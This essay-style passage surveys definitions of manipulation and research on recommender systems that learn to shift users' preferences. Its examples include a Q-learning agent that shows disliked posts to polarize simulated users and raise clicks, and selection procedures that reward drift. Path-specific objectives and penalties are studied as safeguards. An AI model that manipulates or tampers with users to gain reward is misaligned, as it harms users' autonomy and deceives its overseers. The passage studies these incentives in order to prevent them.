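After splitting the node, the designer still has to decide whether the arrow from message to emotion is legitimate. A definition of manipulation might settle this. Robert Noggle reviews the main candidates in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026).

One candidate definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reason. This suits a causal graph because it concerns the route an influence takes. A designer would approve the paths that go through deliberation and cut the others. But read strictly, the definition covers little besides subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning. It misses guilt trips and nagging, because their targets do deliberate.

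The definition covers too much if it is read loosely, so that any non-rational influence counts. It would rule out the photograph, although graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative even when they contain no new information. It would also rule out asking people to imagine how they would feel in someone else's place, and dressing up for a job interview. A designer could reply that some emotional appeals are rational, but would then have to say which ones, which the definition was supposed to do.

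Massimo Renzo has recently argued that manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons rather than bypass it, so that the person's own reasoning serves the manipulator's plan. If he is right, arrows are hard to label because manipulation can travel through the deliberation node along the same ones as an honest argument. Cutting the paths that bypass that node would not stop it.

### Hidden influence

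*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence on people's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they decide. On this definition, nutrition labels are not manipulative, but placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it is meant to work without the customer noticing. The photograph of the lung used to warn smokers would not count as manipulative, since any smoker can see what it is for.

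Whether an influence is hidden depends partly on what the user knows about it, which the arrow alone does not represent. If the cafeteria put up a sign explaining the layout, the position of the food might still affect what people take, but the influence would no longer be hidden. To apply the definition, a designer would need another node for the user's knowledge of the influence.

The value of that node would differ from user to user. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply used a manipulative tactic. The participants readily noticed false claims of authority and intrusions on privacy, but they often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behavior. A flattering reply can therefore be covert influence on one person and open influence on another. Carroll, Chan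 and colleagues argue that asking people whether they noticed an influence is unreliable, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes. They also point out that few people understand how recommender systems work, so much of what a feed does to its users may already count as covert.

Some manipulation is also open. Noggle gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone and hides neither the method nor the aim. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. That may be true of guilt trips, but it is hard to believe of nagging, which usually works without concealment.

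*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on concealed aims, and defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. This definition fits a shopping assistant that secretly favors a sponsor's products. It gives little help with choosing arrows, because the agent has the same objective whichever path it uses. Telling users what the agent maximizes would reveal the objective for every path at once.

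### Trickery and pressure

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation. The photograph would then be manipulative if it made smokers more afraid than the risk warrants. The same causal path could cause reasonable fear in one smoker and excessive fear in another, so the designer would have to judge the resulting emotion as well as the path.

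An agent can also trick people through the arrow from message to evidence, which looked safe. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a friend about recent plane crashes to keep them from flying. Every statement is true, but the friend may greatly overestimate the danger. A designer could reward only messages that bring the user's estimate closer to the true risk, but that would mean rewarding correct beliefs, which treating beliefs as delicate was meant to make unnecessary.

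A third family of definitions treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as a threat to sulk. Pressure is easier to place in a graph. If a companion chatbot tells users that it will be hurt when they log off, it influences them by making them expect a downside to leaving. The designer can add a node for that expected downside and cut the paths through it. However, a navigation app that warns of a toll also makes users expect a downside, so the node should include only downsides that the agent itself creates.

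Recent work has tried to explain why people call both trickery and pressure manipulation, though the two seem to have little in common. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads someone into a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen, who denies that manipulation is typically bad, argued in the same year that no definition will work, because manipulation is a cluster of features that an influence can have to a greater or lesser degree. If Cohen is right that manipulation is a matter of degree, any division of causal arrows into approved and forbidden ones imposes a sharp cutoff where the actual difference is gradual.

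Designers may not need to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Anne Barnhill's suggestion that it is often more useful to identify the specific feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. For the photograph, designers would ask whether it is acceptable to frighten smokers beyond what they understand.

Michael Klenk's account of manipulation implies that choosing which causal paths to allow could not solve the problem. Klenk holds that people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons to that person. An agent that maximizes sign-ups counts only sign-ups, whether it gets them with figures or photographs. A path-specific objective changes which sign-ups count, but it does not make the agent look for good reasons to give. The agent would send figures because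 they score well, and would send misleading ones if those scored better along the approved path.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe possible definitions of manipulation in terms of the system's incentives, its intent, the covertness of its influence and the harm it does, but they do not settle on one definition.

A causal diagram can show a possible incentive, but incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An untrained system with random parameters could in principle manipulate someone by chance, and a trained system may never discover a form of manipulation that would help it achieve its objective.

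They say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. Suppose a system covertly harms a user with an action that its training rewards, but takes that action only once, at random, while exploring. This seems more like an accident than manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues use a simpler notion, in which an agent intentionally influences a state if it has an incentive to control that state and does influence it. By that standard, a path-specific objective removes the intent along with the incentive. We can't use either notion to label the arrows in advance, since both describe an agent that already has its objective.

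Harm is not the same as manipulation, which makes it an imperfect basis for deciding which paths to cut. Making people organ donors by default greatly increases registrations, largely because people seldom bother to change a default. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say it harms people by overriding their autonomy. Judging harm also means comparing a person with how they would otherwise have been. If users would have become more polarized without the feed, designers have to decide whether preventing this is a benefit or an intrusion.

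To avoid judging which influence is legitimate, some researchers class all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that this definition would cover a program that orders math exercises so that pupils learn more. Such a program earns its reward by changing what pupils believe, so if a designer treated those beliefs as delicate and cut every causal path through them, the program would have no incentive to teach.

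### Why the model cannot supply the labels

A system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and an AI trainer could nudge Diana off her couch. Bob and Diana give identical ratings, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two cases also have the same states, actions and transitions. If the right policy is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, and a system may face either case, any objective calculated from this formal structure alone will be wrong in one of them.

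The causal diagrams are the same too. In each, the system's action changes a person's state of mind, which affects later ratings. But a path-specific objective can treat the two cases differently, because the designer specifies the approved arrows separately from the diagram. The designer could keep the arrow from the trainer's nudges to Diana's state of mind and cut the matching arrow for Bob. This is an advantage over objectives that use only the ratings, but it works because the designer has already judged the two cases.

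Deciding which paths are legitimate is also harder when one system produces both legitimate and illegitimate influence. A social feed may show conspiracy theories and exercise videos to the same person, and a diagram with one arrow from posts to state of mind represents the effects of both. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a feed also influences people's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties. The designers would need to judge each of these influences separately or find a general rule that gave acceptable results for all of them.

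One reply is that the model omits accuracy. If the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer's claims about exercise are true, adding a node for accuracy would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that designers could ever collect all the relevant information. The node also helps only if the designer has already decided that accuracy is what matters, and it would not distinguish the facts about plane crashes from the photograph of the lung, because both were accurate.

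### Letting users decide

If the labels have to come from outside the model, designers could ask the users. People have preferences about their own preferences, often called meta-preferences. Someone may want to become more interested in mathematics or less interested in celebrity gossip. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on the site next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. It could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. With a path-specific objective, a user could approve the path through an interest in mathematics and exclude the path through anger.

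The answer depends on when the platform asks. If it asks afterwards, its influence may already have changed the person's answer, as with Bob, who would approve of his conversion once converted. If those answers also determined the score, the agent could gain by changing them, as with the Sunday survey. Asking beforehand avoids this but can give too much weight to an earlier self. Diana, for example, refuses to be nudged while she is tired and is glad of the nudge only once she is energized.

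Meta-preferences also may not exclude everything that critics call manipulation. Most participants in Shi and colleagues' study resisted the tactics they recognized as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some manipulative replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. Carroll, Chan and colleagues see two further limits. Platforms' financial interests conflict with the wishes of users who want to spend less time on them, and there may be some requests that no platform should grant.

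In the changing-reward model, people rate what the system does but cannot directly rate a change in themselves. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can also rate a change from one reward function to another. This would let Bob object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, not only to seeing conspiracy theories. However, the original Bob and the influenced Bob could rate the same change differently, so the designer would still have to choose which rating to use.

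Nora Ammann instead looks for a general account of legitimate change. The 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. Ammann concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. This is also the core claim of *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*.

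Cutting a path removes the agent's reward for changing someone's values, but it does not satisfy the second requirement, because the agent can still obstruct a change that the person has good reason to make. The agent with the fixed baseline did this when the injured runner wanted to stop.

A theory of legitimacy also needs a test that designers can apply. One candidate is self-determination, which counts a change as legitimate if the person directs it. But suppose someone signs a legal agreement that restricts their future self, and the future self objects. The earlier self directed the arrangement, but the later self can reasonably complain of having had no say in it.

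### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Legislators have had to decide which kinds of influence are illegitimate before philosophers agree on the answer. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under two conditions. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

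*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which predates the final law, proposed using incentives, intent and covertness to decide which techniques are "purposefully" manipulative. The intent criterion would exclude a system that manipulates someone only by chance. The paper treats covertness as a good but imperfect sign of manipulation. The final law covers a technique's effects as well as its objective, so removing an agent's incentive to distort decisions would not alone determine whether the law's ban on manipulation applies. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines place lawful persuasion outside the ban and describe it as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy.

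Requiring significant harm makes the ban much narrower than most philosophical definitions. A feed that covertly made its users somewhat fonder of celebrity gossip would probably not violate it. The photograph of the lung would be even less likely to, since a smoker who signs up for a course on quitting is unlikely to suffer significant harm. A designer could therefore comply with the Act and still reward an agent for frightening smokers more than the evidence does.

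## Preference shift in recommender systems

The first studies of whether recommenders learn to change their users used simulated users. A simulation keeps an exact record of each user's preferences, which no platform has, and researchers can rerun it with a different recommender to see what would have happened.

### Short-sighted learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the choice of training procedure can lead a recommender to pursue gains from changing its users, even if it learns only from the next click and those gains come later. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future data, such as a change in who uses a recommender or in what they like. Krueger et al. call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner would not act on it however long it trained,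 and "revealed" if it would.

They studied population-based training, in which several learners train in parallel and, at regular intervals, copies of the best-performing fifth replace the worst-performing fifth. Each learner optimizes only one step ahead, but selection compares results after many steps. A learner that happened to change its environment early may be doing better by then, in which case the procedure copies it, even though its own learning rule never rewarded the change.

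Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that considers only the current reward should therefore defect, and ordinary learners did. But under population-based training, large populations with frequent selection often learned to cooperate. Cooperating earns more in total, but in this test it represents behavior the designers want to prevent, such as giving up a click today to have a more predictable user tomorrow.

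The same thing can happen without a selection step. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs from a specially chosen starting point, even when it ignored all later rewards. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it was mostly comparing cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, with defection after defection, worth −1/2.

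Their remedy, context swapping, gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment therefore leaves the benefit to the next learner that arrives. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learners, except in a population of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

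### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and more loyal types arrive more often. The recommender predicts which type of article the user will click and puts one of that type at the top of the page. The user's loyalty then grows in proportion to their interest in that article, and their interest in its topic grows too. If $W_{x,y}$ is the interest of user type $x$ in topic $y$, the update is

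$$W_{x,y} \leftarrow W_{x,y} + 0.003, \qquad W_x \leftarrow \frac{W_x}{\lVert W_x \rVert}.$$

The second step rescales the user's ten interests so that their squares add up to 1, so more interest in one topic leaves less for the others. Users who are equally interested in every topic start at 0.32 for each. After 100 articles on a single topic, their interest is about 0.56 in that topic and about 0.28 in each of the others, so a recommender that keeps recommending the same topic makes its users easier to predict.

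Twenty recommenders trained in parallel, each with its own population of users, with selection every ten steps. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up almost the whole audience.

Faster drift might be a by-product of better predictions, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Selection was associated with less drift when accuracy was below about 60% and with more drift when it was above that. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

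Context swapping did not help on the news site. It slowed learning when there was no selection and did not noticeably reduce drift when there was selection. The 20 user populations had diverged, so what a recommender learned from one was often wrong for the next.

### The path-specific version

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the same simulation, using 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, so a recommender could gain by winning regular readers through good service, but not by changing what they liked.

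The procedure used the path-specific score only to select recommenders. Each recommender still learned from the clicks its simulated users actually made. Every ten steps, the procedure ranked the recommenders by how well they would have done if their users' interests had followed a baseline.

In an invented example, one recommender has shown users mostly football and now gets 36 clicks per 100 articles, while another has shown a mix of topics and gets 34. If users still had their baseline interests, the first would get 31 and the second 34. Ordinary selection copies the first recommender because it gets more clicks now, while path-specific selection copies the second because it would get more clicks under the baseline interests.

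The experiment tested a fixed baseline, a policy baseline of random recommendations, and a state baseline. All three kept users' interests closer to where they began than ordinary selection did, with little loss of accuracy. The improvements were similar, though the policy baseline did marginally better. The mix of user types changed as fast as under ordinary selection. This was intended, because the designers had left the incentive to build loyalty in place.

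In these experiments, context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests drifted further.

Random recommendations also caused drift. On average they add equally to every interest, which slowly pulls each user towards liking all ten topics the same amount. Some of the drift that remained under the path-specific score therefore comes from how the simulated users work, and an accurate recommender adds to it by repeating each user's favorite topics.

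The experiment shows that the objective weakens selection for recommenders that benefit from changing their users. But the test conditions were ideal, because the procedure had direct access to users' interests in the simulator and, for the policy baseline, to the exact effect of random articles on those interests.

### A recommender that plans ahead

A recommender that maximizes clicks over a whole session can learn to change users' preferences without any selection step. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning agent to make 30 recommendations in a row to one of five simulated users. Each recommended post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two types.

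The simulation had one rule for changing preferences. When users saw posts from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, though they describe their version as greatly simplified.

The agent learned to exploit this rule with every user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out which side they were on. It then showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, before returning to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often.

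This can increase the expected number of clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would get an expected $30 \times 0.4 = 12$ clicks from the strong left user. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise the click probability for left-wing posts to 0.75, the session would get an expected $10 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.75 = 16$ clicks. The expected total would still exceed 12 if the agent needed 16 right-wing posts to reach that probability, but not if it needed 17.

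Kasirzadeh and Evans count this as exploiting user tampering, because showing posts that users dislike would gain nothing if recommendations did not affect preferences. They chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy, so their result shows what that policy looks like in this small world. A large commercial system has to approximate and might not find the best policy.

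### Inferring preferences from logs

A platform's records show what it offered users and what they chose, but not what they wanted. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to infer users' preferences from such records and to predict, before deploying a new recommender, how it would change those preferences.

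They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x$. The value of the item to the user is the product $u_t^\top x$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The method has four steps:

1. Assume a rule for how preferences produce choices. In their rule, the probability of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the list on offer, multiplied by $e^{\beta u_t^\top x}$. The larger $\beta$ is, the less random the choices are.
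2. Train a neural network to read a user's history and output a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. Adjust it until the choices that these preferences imply match the recorded ones.
3. To test a new recommender, let it offer a list to the simulated user, and draw a choice using the predicted preferences.
4. Add the list and the choice to the history, and repeat.

The network never receives the true preferences, so its output depends on the assumed choice rule. When Carroll and colleagues gave it a somewhat wrong rule, it predicted preferences nearly as well. The wrong rule also predicted choices less well, an error a real platform could detect.

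The experiments used simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users chose less randomly when their preferences lay near certain directions, so a recommender could gain by shifting their preferences toward those directions. The training data were 10,000 histories of ten steps each, collected under a mixture of recommenders.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues do not try to define good or bad changes in preferences. They name a few "safe shifts" that they trust, and penalize a recommender for departing from them. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur under random recommendations, which they call the natural shift. The distance between a user's actual preferences and safe ones is

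$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(u_t)^\top x_t - (u_t^{\text{safe}})^\top x_t\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chose. The distance is large if users value what they choose much more than they would have with the safe preferences.

If a designer subtracts $\lambda_1 D_{\text{initial}} + \lambda_2 D_{\text{natural}}$ from total engagement, the terms at each step combine into

$$(1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\,u_t^\top x_t + \lambda_1\, u_0^\top x_t + \lambda_2\,(u_t^{\text{natural}})^\top x_t.$$

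In the experiments, the three terms had equal weight, which corresponds to setting both $\lambda$s to $1/3$. The penalized recommender therefore maximized the sum of the chosen item's ratings under the user's current, initial, and natural preferences.

The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated histories, for recommenders that trained on the true simulated users:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
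|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender achieved the most engagement by driving users' preferences away from where they started and into one small region. The items users chose had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to both safe shifts. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalized long-term recommender, a larger loss than the "slight" one Carroll and colleagues describe. It was about 8% lower than with the unpenalized recommender that looked only one step ahead.

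A real platform would have to train its recommender on a learned model of users. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalized recommender scored a total of 15.52 with the true users, and the unpenalized one scored 3.36. Estimates from the learned model ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalized recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. This overestimate matters because the unpenalized recommender changed users most, so it is the one a platform would most need to detect.

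### What is path-specific in this design

The second and third ratings resemble a path-specific score because they use preferences that the recommender did not produce. The natural shift is close to a policy baseline with random recommendations, and the initial preferences are a fixed baseline.

The whole objective is still a penalty, and it leaves the recommender with incentives to control what users want. The first term is ordinary engagement, so it still rewards any change in the user that increases engagement. All three terms also score the item that the user chooses with their actual preferences. Users who keep their initial tastes go on choosing items that score highly under those tastes. A causal path therefore runs from the recommendations through the user's current preferences to the score, even in the second and third terms.

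To make the design path-specific, a designer would drop the first term and let a simulated user with the baseline preferences choose from the list as well as rate the choice. The predictive model could already supply such choices. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the real user's preferences or by preserving them. But unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty gives the recommender a reason to avoid harmful changes that would otherwise occur as side effects.

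### Field experiments on real feeds

In all of these simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how users change, so evidence about real feeds has to come from experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds. These experiments have mostly measured political attitudes, which are easier to survey than tastes in general. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Later experiments, all of which included X (formerly Twitter), have found small effects.

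*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some feeds and added more of them to others. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Compared with control groups, warmth rose by 2.1 points among participants who saw fewer of these posts (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1) and fell by 2.5 points among those who saw more (0.2 to 4.8).

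About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so they probably were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while reading, but these effects had faded by the final survey. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the same election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Some moved constructive posts up, while others added news from a range of outlets or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party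 and towards the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100. Only two of the five had a statistically significant effect individually. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds, which probably made the effects smaller.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 X users to keep a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of policy priorities and views on current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not move in the opposite direction, and neither switch affected party allegiance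 or hostility between parties.

The accounts people followed help explain this asymmetry. Users who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off kept the accounts they already followed. However, the users had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may also differ in ways Gauthier and colleagues could not measure.

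The asymmetry also matters for the choice of baseline. A chronological feed, which no algorithm ranks, can still reflect the algorithm's influence when a designer uses it as the default policy. If it starts from a user's present state, it includes accounts the user followed because of the algorithm. To remove that influence, the designer would have to simulate a different list of accounts as well as a different order of posts.

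### Effects without evidence of an incentive

These experiments show that changing a feed can change what people think, which supports the arrow from posts to opinions in the causal diagram. A recommender has an incentive to change opinions only if the changed opinions also lead to more clicks, and none of the experiments isolates that effect.

The engagement results cannot show whether changed attitudes led people to engage more. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in sessions, reposts, likes or time spent. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Both studies measured engagement while the groups were seeing different posts, so the results combine the appeal of the posts with any effect of changed attitudes. To separate the two, an experimenter could show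 everyone the same posts in the same order after the treatment and check whether the people whose attitudes had changed clicked more.

The political change in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment could be a side effect, since an algorithm that maximized only the next click might choose the same posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Activists' posts were more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from news organizations were less than half as common.

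The designers chose most of Stray and colleagues' rankings to reduce hostility between parties, but the algorithms scored posts for qualities such as compassion or reasoning, or for their likely appeal to both parties. No algorithm received a higher score if a user became less hostile, so none had a control incentive over users' attitudes. A path-specific objective would have allowed these rankings but would not have led to them.

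The experiments don't show whether the influence was harmful. Less hostility between parties sounds like an improvement, but participants in Stray and colleagues' treatment groups also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in political views, and there may be no defensible way to rank those views as better or worse.

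### Simulators that predict several responses

Recent recommenders make some of the comparisons that a path-specific objective needs, though for a different purpose. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to simulate users of a Chinese short-video platform. Given up to 150 of a user's past videos and reactions, the model predicts whether the user would like, share, save or dislike a new video and what comment they might leave. The raw data cover 2.5 million users and 636 million reactions.

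The simulator then trains a second, smaller model to recommend items. For each user history, the recommender proposes several items, and the simulator predicts the user's reaction to each. A platform's logs cannot provide this comparison, because they record only the reaction to the item the user saw. In the experiments, the reward was the predicted rating from 1 to 5, and training made the recommender more likely to propose items that scored above the average for the same history. On English-language shopping and local-review data, a recommender with 1.7 billion parameters matched or outperformed much larger language models at picking the item a user preferred.

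"Counterfactual" here means that the item varies while the history stays the same. The objective is the predicted rating of the next item and excludes later rewards, so the recommender has no incentive to make users easier to please later. It could still gain when an item influences the user's rating of that same item, because the simulator learned from reactions that people gave after watching. Those people had already spent time on the platform, so the simulator treats any tastes they acquired there as their own.

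The safeguard against long-term influence would disappear if designers used the same simulator to maximize ratings over a whole session. Li and colleagues form the next state by adding each item, along with the predicted reaction, to the user's history. An early item could then change how the simulated user responds to later ones, and a recommender could learn to exploit that, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's agent did. To make the objective path-specific, the designers would need to simulate a second history for each user, in which a default recommender chose the items, and rate every candidate item against that history instead.

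## Influence that remains after the incentive is removed

A path-specific recommender is neither rewarded nor penalized when its user's preferences change, so it is indifferent to them and does not protect them. An agent that protects preferences will accept a lower score to leave them alone, or will try to stop other people from changing them. An indifferent agent does neither, so the user's preferences can still change as a side effect of the best-scoring posts.

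### When both agents choose the same post

In the earlier example, holding opinions fixed made the recommender switch from pandas to cats, because users were less likely to click on a first panda post than on a cat post. In an invented variant, users click on the first panda post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, and everything else stays the same. With opinions held fixed, five panda posts now score

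$$0.6 + 0.6^2 + 0.6^3 + 0.6^4 + 0.6^5 \approx 1.38.$$

| | Actual expected clicks | Clicks with opinions held fixed | Users who come to love pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 | none |
| Five panda posts | 3.0 | 1.38 | 60% |

The path-specific agent shows pandas, just as an ordinary agent would. It gets no credit for the 1.62 clicks that come from changed opinions, but showing pandas scores highest even without those clicks, and 60% of users still change their opinions.

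Suppose the site also has otter posts, which users click with probability 0.59 and which never change anyone's tastes. Five of them score 1.35. The agent would lose less than 0.04 points per user by choosing otters over pandas, but it still chooses pandas because its objective doesn't penalize changing users' tastes.

Carey notes that a real recommender could do the same if the most persuasive videos are also the ones users would click before their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues' simulations include a similar case. Their unpenalized recommender that looked only one step ahead could not gain from users' later preferences, yet it pushed those preferences towards the same region as the long-term recommender did, though less strongly.

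### Stability

Indifference is safe only for preferences that are stable, meaning hard to harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots, but not when it is handled at random or even used as a mallet.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" draws a parallel with computer security. Making users type "Delete my_repo" before they erase their files prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. A secret password guards against both. Path-specific objectives remove the agent's reason to attack, so they suit systems that resist accidents but not attacks.

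An invented example shows what stability requires of a feed. A platform has 1,000 posts, which differ in their immediate appeal and in how many extra clicks they bring by changing opinions. Both quantities follow a bell curve with the same spread. An ordinary agent picks the post with the highest sum, and a path-specific agent picks the one with the most appeal. The table gives the chosen post's expected effect on opinions, in standard deviations above the average post:

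| Correlation between appeal and effect on opinions | Ordinary agent | Path-specific agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If appeal and persuasiveness are unrelated, the path-specific agent's choice is no more persuasive than a random post. If they are positively correlated, choosing for appeal also selects for persuasiveness, and at a correlation of 1 the two agents choose the same post. Farquhar and colleagues describe such a case, in which the content that most interests people, given their current world-view, would also radicalize them. They call for research on these "incentivized side-effects" and suggest using path-specific agents to study them.

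A single example of ordinary behavior harming a state shows that the state is unstable. The simulated news site was unstable, since even random recommendations made users' interests drift. Proving stability is much harder, because if a state is easy to harm on purpose, an agent with no such purpose might still take the same harmful actions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical matter and comes in degrees. They add that earlier proposals, such as decoupled approval and frozen preference models, also depend on stability without acknowledging it.

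"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" argues that stability is a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The argument from competing pressures is weaker for a large feed. Campaigners and advertisers push people in many directions, so their efforts partly cancel out, but one recommender that serves millions of people may push them all the same way.

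Trials of the agent itself would be better evidence. A platform could randomly assign users to the path-specific feed or to a trusted default, and survey their preferences months later. The small average effects in the field experiments on existing feeds are some evidence of stability, at least for political attitudes over a few weeks. But an average can hide rare, severe harm. If a trial with 3,000 users finds no one who became an extremist, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). On a platform with 100 million users, that would be 100,000 people.

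### Impact incentives

Some side effects are predictable, because every policy that gets the top score has them. Carey defines an impact incentive to cover these as well as deliberate influence. The definition compares the optimal policies with a baseline policy $\pi'$. There is an impact incentive on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\delta\big(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big) > c$$

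for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise terms. Here $W^\pi$ is the value of $W$ under policy $\pi$, $\delta$ is a measure of distance, and $c$ is a threshold. In the new panda example, take showing cats as the baseline. A user who would click on the first panda post comes to love pandas under the optimal policy but not under the baseline. The path-specific agent therefore has an impact incentive on opinions, although it has no control incentive on them.

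The two incentives have different graphical criteria. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) illustrates the criterion for control incentives with a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the test results, so attendance admits a control incentive.

The example can also include a café next to the lecture hall, which sells less coffee when attendance falls. Coffee sales do not affect test results, so they admit no control incentive, but they do admit an impact incentive. An impact incentive requires only directed paths from the decision to the variable and from the decision to a utility node, so the variable does not have to lie on the path to the utility.

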